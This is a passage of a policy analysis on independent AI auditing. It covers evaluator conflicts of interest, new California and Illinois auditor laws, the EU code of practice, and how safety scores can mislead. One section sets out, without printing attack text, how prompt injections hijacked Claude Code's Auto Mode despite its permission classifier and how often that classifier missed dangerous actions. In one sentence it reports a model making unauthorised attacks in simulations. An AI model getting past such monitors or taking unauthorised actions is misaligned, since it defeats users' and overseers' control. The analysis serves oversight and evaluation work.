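They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would stop people from auditing safeguards they had just helped to build, or from taking a well-paid job at a company right after giving it a favorable report. But they would also reduce the supply of qualified people, and the same authors want the number of auditors to grow quickly. A rule that covered only a person's former employer would reduce the supply less, since an engineer who left OpenAI could still audit Google, but an engineer who kept their OpenAI shares would then have a financial stake in Google's failure.

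There is less agreement about how evaluators should be paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, and it is hard to see how the field could grow without this. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need money but call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

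They also propose an organisation to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new organisation would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. AEF-1's checklist depends much more on trust, because the evaluator answers the questions about itself.

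### Objections to the conflict rules

Some supporters of outside assessment worry that bad rules could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The centre is a member of the Forum, and its chief technologist signed the letter.

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which he posted on 28 November, argued that most of the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry and to effective altruist funders. People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), posted on 3 December, he called the standard "Swiss cheese". It runs to 19 pages, while the International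 Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers conflicts of interest in about a page. He complained that the standard draws almost entirely on writing about AI, with little sign of the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares when he left, and now evaluates it. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, runs the charity that pays for the evaluator's work. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

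That claim is narrow because requirement 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and an honest evaluator in this position would have plenty to disclose. But a general duty lets the evaluator decide what counts as a conflict. People tend to judge their own conflicts leniently, and specific questions leave less room for that.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

The objection about employment is the easiest to confirm, because the checklist question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left such a job last week, or has an offer for one, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it existed within the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

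Bak-Coleman found evaluators with past or prospective ties to the companies they evaluated. One of METR's evaluators on the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, then worked on METR's May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his old job. Luke Hewitt, a former OpenAI consultant, later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

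These cases don't show that anyone softened a finding. The first is partly to METR's credit, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR disclosed more than the checklist question required, which suggests that the general duty, or METR's own standards, can lead to fuller disclosure. Cunningham's case suggests that readers should not count on either to do so.

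The Forum could close this gap by asking about the past four years and about any discussion of future work. Journals mostly ask authors to disclose such ties rather than banning them, so evaluators need not lose any staff. It is harder to decide whether someone in talks about a job should stay on the evaluation. A cooling-off period like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would settle this by delaying when that person could start the job.

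#### Control by a competitor

Requirement 2.2 covers only control by the system provider. If Anthropic controlled an evaluator that tested OpenAI's models, that would not break the requirement, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake Anthropic held. Bak-Coleman is also right about this gap. He compares the requirement with the rules that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology set for the panels that write their guidelines. Those rules treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. The member may then join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

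His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing in the public announcements indicates that Anthropic has any control over the firm, and a small investor normally wouldn't. Still, a reader of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know about the investment.

The Forum's letter is stricter than its standard because it would bar ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general, not only by the company under evaluation. Adding that phrase to requirement 2.2 would answer most of the objection, though a minority stake like Anthropic's might not count as ownership.

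#### Relatives and donors

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too soft on family, friends and colleagues. Transluce's policy automatically removes an evaluator whose husband has a significant stake in the developer, but not one whose sister does. A policy can't cover every relative, since few people know what their cousins own. But an evaluator would usually know if a brother or sister had founded the company under test. Asking evaluators what they know of their close relatives' interests would reveal this without requiring anyone to investigate their family.

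He objects that donors can hold stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose. Transluce's policy has a similar gap. When Transluce publishes findings, it must disclose funding from the developer, its immediate competitors and their employees. An early investor in Anthropic who never worked there is in none of these groups, but could own far more of the company than most of its staff. The policy requires Transluce to disclose information relevant to potential conflicts, "including" these kinds of funding, so Transluce could choose to mention the investor. A stronger rule would require evaluators to ask their largest donors about holdings in AI companies and publish the answers.

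#### The lure of future access

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Better disclosure would not help much, because every evaluator who needs a developer's cooperation has this conflict of interest, and readers already know it.

An evaluator can have a large incentive to soften its findings even when no payment formally depends on them. Suppose it has a one-year contract that the developer renews with a probability of 90% each year. On average, it can expect nine more contracts. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, and later renewals stay at 90%, the evaluator can expect only six more, or three fewer (0.6 × 10, counting the next contract and the nine expected after it). METR takes no fees from developers for its evaluations, so if a developer ended the relationship, METR would lose no income but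 would lose the access it needs for those evaluations.

The letter's ban on retaliation addresses this problem more directly than AEF-1's disclosure rules. But a developer that doesn't renew a contract can always give another reason, such as a change of priorities or a cheaper bid. A contract signed before the first report that guaranteed access for several years would protect the evaluator better, because the developer could not withdraw access after reading a finding it disliked. The pressure would return as the contract neared its end, unless someone other than the developer chose the next evaluator.

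## The case for state-registered auditors and the objections to it

When a developer chooses its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason not to annoy it. Supporters of regulation argue that only public authority can change this. Unlike a voluntary standard such as AEF-1, a law can require every large developer to undergo an audit, so evaluators no longer have to wait for an invitation. It can also give a public agency the power to decide who is fit to do the work and to bar people who break the rules.

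Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote one of California's two new laws on AI auditors. Her office compared AI audits to financial audits, according to a July 2025 California legislative committee analysis. Investors trust financial auditors partly because listed companies must hire one, and partly because a public body can punish an auditor who helps a client mislead investors. California has set rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, while Illinois requires the audits but has not set up a body to approve the auditors.

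### California's verification organizations

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable methods. The agency must publish its criteria and write procedures for suspending or removing an organization by 1 January 2028.

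The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The applicant should have no "operational or management dependence" on a company it assesses, and that company should not control its conclusions. The applicant may charge the company a market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

These rules are weakest on financial dependence. A firm that earned 80% of its income from one developer could still qualify if it persuaded the agency that the money did not affect its judgement, and that claim is hard to prove or disprove. However, each organization must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, and the report must include any change in its funding that is relevant to its independence.

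The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that civil servants don't. Rival companies are also unlikely to agree on a rule that favours one of them, but they would all benefit from lenient auditors.

SB 813 states that no company has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California.

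### The auditor registry

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, California already requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, so an auditor might check whether a developer has the required framework. A public leaderboard of jailbreak resistance would probably not count, nor would a test that a bank commissions to choose between two vendors.

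An earlier version of SB 813, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had auditors assess whether the AI system itself met state law's minimum safety and reliability requirements. Legislators replaced this with the wording about controls. A buyer will therefore learn more about the company than about its model from a covered audit, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Registering is easy. An auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure for its audits. The law sets no exam and no minimum experience. It is stricter about how auditors behave once they have registered:

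- An auditor must turn down the work if it has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit is not enough by itself to disqualify it.
- It cannot audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part.
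- The auditor cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The rule on job talks goes further than AEF-1. In a covered audit, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the team. But legislators dropped a clause from earlier drafts that would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. An auditor who wants a job there only has to wait until the audit is over, and may not want to upset a future employer during it.

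Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards counts as meeting the independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints. This does not necessarily weaken those rules, because accountants have had decades to develop their own rules on conflicts of interest. However, an accountant and another auditor doing the same work could answer to different bodies.

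AB 1405 does little for buyers directly. The auditor's report must describe the results, the deficiencies and any material gaps in the evidence or access, but the auditor gives it to the audited company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or file it with the state. The law also does not give the auditor any power to demand documents or a model.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires any company to commission an audit. Both laws make more sense as preparation for such a requirement. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they were the first step in building the infrastructure for mandatory audits, and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

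### Audits that developers cannot decline

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared the American laws and bills on AI auditing in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The table shows four of the measures they covered.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo an audit | Who approves auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
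| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody (pilot scheme) | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organizations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No body specified |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July. StateScoop reported that he said states had to protect people because the federal government was "unwilling to step in". The act's audit requirement does not apply to smaller developers. The audits concern catastrophic risks, so they would not cover an assistant that leaks customers' account details.

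The act requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. If an auditor that depends on developers' fees counts as financially independent, developers will have to hire an auditor but can still shop for a lenient one. A state that required audits and also approved the auditors would make that harder.

#### The EU's code of practice

The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in some other way that it complies.

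The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Before release, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

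Either exception could exempt much of what the rule is meant to cover, because the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as the old one, and qualified evaluators are scarce.

Evaluators get better terms after release. Signatories must give a sufficient number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. A developer cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would increase the risk. California's laws have no comparable rules on access or publication. But the code has no licensing scheme, so developers still choose their evaluators before release.

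### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

Kalkar and colleagues want public authorities to do more than approve auditors. They argue that developers still control the terms of evaluation, whether they pay evaluators or only invite them in. Rumman Chowdhury, who has criticised companies that grade themselves, is a co-author. Two of the organisations behind the paper, Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, could gain from a larger role for outside evaluators.

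Under the proposal, an evaluator would record a plan before testing that states the question, the version of the system and the evidence the evaluator needs. A public or standalone oversight body would check that the evaluator's requests were proportionate. If the company refused a request, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision.

Some evidence would still be missing, so Kalkar and colleagues propose that a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result. Suppose Finch, one of the invented vendors from earlier, hires an organization to check ten safeguards. Finch provides full records for eight, which pass, and withholds the records for the other two. If the report can record only passes and failures, Finch can advertise that it passed every check the organization completed. Under the proposal, the report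 would also list two findings of insufficient evidence, so a bank would know to ask about those safeguards.

Finch might still prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence" to a failure. If its records showed that fraudsters had already beaten the two safeguards, Finch would still do better to withhold the records unless buyers and regulators treated that finding almost as severely as a failure. Treating it that way would sometimes be unfair, because the company under review may not have the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency could not give the state's auditors reliable data about its own algorithm because it depended on an outside developer for it. They therefore want the law to require developers to share information when an evaluator assesses a customer's system.

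They also want each finding to apply only to a specific version and use, not to a developer or brand. Every evaluation would produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations. That would give buyers much more than AB 1405 does, since Finch could not cite an audit of its fraud controls as proof that it is a safe company.

Kalkar and colleagues criticise current laws for concentrating on frontier developers and catastrophes, when hospitals, banks and employers also need evidence about the AI systems they use. The criticism is fair, but acting on it would be expensive. They acknowledge that there are few qualified evaluators and that much of the knowledge needed to design a system of independent verification does not yet exist. They would limit the demand by requiring verification only for risky uses. A model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting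 emails.

### The White House's preference for self-policing

The Trump administration has mostly preferred to let the industry police itself. A White House official told Curi that AI companies have the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds". The official added that the companies could slow their own models down if they thought the situation was so dire. Some officials think existing evaluators are too close to the developers.

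Companies understand their models best and can change a test in a week, whereas California has given itself until 2028 just to write criteria. But the companies still have an incentive to report good news. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but rested "only" on their goodwill.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally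 binding", and its text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

In December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

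The accord could get outside auditors into all six companies sooner than any American law would, but it could also make later regulation harder. By the time California publishes its criteria, the companies may have spent a year with auditors they chose, and both the companies and the auditors will have reason to argue that the existing arrangements work.

#### Voluntary testing before release

The government also reviews new models under a separate voluntary framework. According to PPC Land, a draft executive order proposed a 90-day review period, but after industry pushback, the order Trump signed in June allows 30 days. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish the evaluation framework it had reviewed with developers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Buyers cannot learn much from a model passing a test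 if they don't know what the test was.

In June the same administration put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. No private evaluator could have done that. But the shortened review period suggests that developers can pressure governments too, so public authority does not guarantee independence from developers.

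### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

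The objections to licensing are reasonable. A licensing office could become a bottleneck when evaluators are scarce, and a hostile administration could refuse licences to evaluators whose politics it disliked. But if the government has to persuade a judge that a catastrophe is imminent, its case will rest heavily on an evaluator's findings. The developer's lawyers will attack the evaluator's competence, and a licence would help to answer them.

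Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, which could affect the rules in California and Illinois. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

### Fragmented rules and an immature science

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed both California laws. In its letter on SB 813 (BSA, 2026), the association called the law premature because the Legislature had not first decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. It also feared that California's criteria would diverge from international standards. A company that sells the same model in California, Illinois and Europe might then have to pay for three audits that check similar things in different ways.

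SB 813 partly answers this objection. It directs the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits a company has already undergone for similar rules if they meet California's requirements. A single federal law would do more to prevent duplication, but none exists, and a state might wait years for one.

OpenAI backed both bills even though its trade association opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A large developer may prefer predictable rules, and it can afford an audit more easily than a startup can.

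The association also argued that methods are still developing and that an official list of approved auditors could favour particular methods too early. The UK's AI Security Institute had similar doubts in 2024 about certifying AI systems. If California had approved an auditor that year for its skill with a particular set of multiple-choice questions, the approval would be little evidence that it could audit today's AI agents.

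This is a strong argument against certifying models, but a weaker one against regulating auditors. A law can forbid an auditor from negotiating for a job with its client even if the science of evaluation is immature. AB 1405 has specific rules on conflicts of interest but leaves methods vague, requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. That is sensible while the methods are changing so quickly. The objection applies more to SB 813, because designating an applicant means vouching for its expertise. The association pointed out that the bill requires no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent check of an applicant's methods.

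The association would rather have companies manage their own risks and write impact assessments. Both can help a careful company find problems, but they leave the developer to judge itself.

### A licence as a sales badge

BSA warned that a state designation "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". California has tried to prevent this by requiring the agency to announce that registering an auditor is not an endorsement, and SB 813 states that registration is not a recommendation of any AI system. But AB 1405 requires auditors to display their registration number "clearly and conspicuously" in all advertising for covered audits, so many buyers will see the number without ever reading the disclaimer.

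Earlier versions of SB 813 would have made certification far more valuable to developers. Under one version, if someone sued over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but not conclusive. BSA thinks even this could push companies to buy audits defensively. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable, but the law offers no similar assurance to a company that never had an audit.

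Registration could mislead buyers even if most auditors were careful. Suppose 100 companies, 80 of which have sound controls, are audited by two registered auditors. The careful auditor passes 95% of the sound companies it audits and 10% of the others, while the lenient one passes everyone. If each audits half of each group, 78 sound companies and 11 unsound ones pass, so a buyer who sees a pass can be about 88% confident that the company's controls are sound.

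But companies know their own weaknesses. If all 20 unsound companies go to the lenient auditor and the sound ones still divide evenly, 78 sound and 20 unsound companies pass. A buyer can then be just under 80% confident that a company that passed is sound, which is no better than picking one of the 100 at random.

Repeating some of the audits would expose the lenient auditor. A third of its 60 clients have unsound controls, so a careful auditor re-examining ten of the 60 at random would expect to fail about three. Pass rates would differ too little to expose it, at 100% for the lenient auditor and 95% for the careful one. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so such checks would be possible, but AB 1405 provides for investigations only after someone reports a violation. Because the audit reports go to satisfied clients, the agency may have to rely on whistleblowers among the auditor's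 staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

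## Whether a good safety score shows a safer product

An honest auditor can still pass a dangerous product if the test misses the danger. Buyers who rely on safety scores assume that the product with the better score is usually safer. A seller can weaken the link between score and safety, without making any false statements, by choosing which attacks to try, which version to test and which results to publish.

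### The perfect score for Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve its actions one by one. In Auto Mode, an automated classifier reviews them instead and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default on its main individual and team plans in August 2026.

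Like other agents, Claude Code can be manipulated by prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test for this and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, nor did any against Claude Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. The same attacks succeeded 42 times (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a similar mode of Codex, OpenAI's rival tool.

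Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that he had hijacked Opus 5 in Auto Mode in 60 to 80% of attempts. He wanted to test the 0.00% against an attack aimed at this particular product. His samples were tiny, with three successes in five runs, three in five and four in five, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

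Both results can be correct because the attackers had different tasks. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Anthropic pointed out that this made the attacks new to every model tested. That is a sensible way to compare products, but a criminal who wants to rob Opus 5 users will refine attacks against that model.

Anthropic was fairly careful in its post. It described the results as a measurement of the underlying model rather than of every safeguard a customer might have, recommended that people still review high-stakes changes themselves, and noted that OpenAI had since updated its own tool. Staff made bolder claims on social media. Boris Cherny of Anthropic posted that layered defences could cut such attacks to approximately zero, according to wunderwuzzi. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt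 injection", quoted another post suggesting that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta", and wrote that he would love to believe it. The trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out.

Crosley reports that Anthropic responded to the successful attacks by saying that Auto Mode is not a security guarantee. That description is fair, but few people would have inferred that from a chart showing 0.00%.

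### What 720 failed attacks can show

Suppose every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 720 attempts, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. A company whose agents read 10,000 pages containing attacks each year could therefore suffer about 40 successful attacks, which would still be consistent with the test result.

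Even that limit is too generous, because running one scenario ten times reveals less than trying ten different attacks. If 2% of all possible scenarios work every time and the rest never work, a tester who draws 72 at random has a 23% chance (0.98⁷²) of drawing none that work, however many times each is repeated. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%. Repeats do catch attacks that work only occasionally, so the right limit probably lies between the earlier one and 4%.

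Neither limit applies to a new kind of attack. Both calculations treat the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks customers will face, but attackers look for whatever works and reuse it.

Luck cannot explain the gap between the two results. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but if the true rate for that attack had been 0.4%, the chance of at least three successes would have been below one in a million. wunderwuzzi was looking for an attack that worked, so the 60 to 80% is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general, and he did not present it as one. For a bank deciding whether to let its agents read web pages while they have access to customer records, one fairly reliable attack probably matters more than the average over 72 others.

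The perfect score is also weak evidence of how well Auto Mode works. With all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The test mostly measured how well the models resist these attacks on their own, but the result appeared in an announcement about the classifier.

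### Several error rates for one product

Other tests of Auto Mode asked how often the classifier lets through something it should block, and they produced much less flattering numbers.

In one study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In another study, Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. Apollo shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

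*Measuring the Permission Gate* cites an Anthropic figure that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use. The paper's own test used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on what the agent could do were not. The miss rate was well above 17%, partly because the agent could do damage by editing files, which the classifier did not monitor.

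| What the test tried | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten runs each | 0% |
| Synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the coding study | 11% |
| Dangerous actions in real use | 17% |
| Attacks aimed at Opus 5 in Auto Mode | 60–80% |

Anthropic kept changing the classifier, so the rows do not all describe the same version. A seller could still quote any row truthfully, and would probably choose the most favorable one.

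The most useful result for a buyer may be the comparison with human approval. The realistic alternative to Auto Mode is a programmer approving requests manually, and users of Claude Code approved 97% of them. Auto Mode could easily be safer than manual approval, even though the 0% score overstates its resistance to a determined attacker.

Another comparison in the same post, which covers real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, is harder to interpret. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in Auto Mode. But Anthropic did not report how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of Auto Mode sessions, there would be 63 serious incidents per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 Auto Mode sessions, making Auto Mode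 slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented, and the coding study makes such a reversal seem unlikely, but a buyer should still ask for the real rates.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable rather than safer. Safetywashing means presenting general gains in capability, or a narrow test result, as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much existing benchmarks allowed this.

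They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted total on which the models differed most. This total became each model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

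The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is 100% if the rankings match exactly, around zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models do worse on safety. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 80%.

MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability. In this benchmark, a language model grades the answers in 80 conversations on how well they match human preferences, and researchers have used the scores to test alignment. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena scores also correlated with training compute about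 as strongly as with capability. A developer could therefore have raised its score on either benchmark by training a bigger model and called the result progress on alignment.

The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and differences in ability tend to outweigh everything else in such a mixed group. A bank choosing between two leading models is comparing products much closer in ability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also measure which answers people like, and few sellers would offer that today as evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Their most lasting finding may be that it was hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability, and they recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation.

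Later results suggest that developers have to work on resistance to attack separately from capability. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 differed from the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by far more than any difference in ability would explain. In Trajectory Labs' test, 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, compared with 0.09% against Anthropic's unguarded models, although OpenAI and Anthropic both make leading models. Greater capability can also reduce safety, as with GPT-6 Astra, which made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. A buyer can therefore put more weight on a test of resistance to attack than on a general "alignment" score.

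### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena also provides the best-known case of selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that the site had let a few large developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper. The site ranked models by which answers users liked, so the case is not evidence that anyone has done this with a safety benchmark, but publishing only the best of many scores would inflate a safety result in the same way.

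Every test score contains some luck. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the true value by chance. If 27 entries are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. With only five entries, it will still be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average.

Suppose a vendor makes 27 versions of the bank's assistant described earlier, which has a true attack success rate of 6%. The versions differ only in trivial ways, and the vendor attacks each one 200 times. On average, 12 attacks succeed per version, but the version with the fewest successes will probably have only about six, by chance. The vendor can then publish that version's rate of 3%, half the true one, with a complete and accurate record of its 200 attacks.

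The vendor need not intend to deceive anyone. Engineers routinely try many versions of a filter and ship the one that scores best, and if the versions really differ, part of the improvement is real. The vendor can correct the score with little extra work by testing the chosen version again on new items and publishing the second result. In the example, the rate would go back to about 6%.

### The tested version and the version on sale

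The model Meta entered on Chatbot Arena was an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the one people could download. A similar dispute arose over a safety-related test shortly before the American midterm elections in November 2026.

A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could have made someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

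Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website, according to McQue's (2026) NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. If so, the choice of interface explains little of the poor result. Anthropic's general point is still right, since a fair test of what voters see should use the website or app, as voters do.

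Anthropic had tested its models on the midterms itself, with more than 600 prompts. Opus 4.7 triggered a web search 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded from this that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". Searching usually helps, but a chatbot can search the web and still give the wrong deadline. A model that searches 95% of the time could therefore still have a high error rate on the nonprofit's test, which measured whether answers were right. A reader who saw only the 95% would probably have taken it for accuracy.

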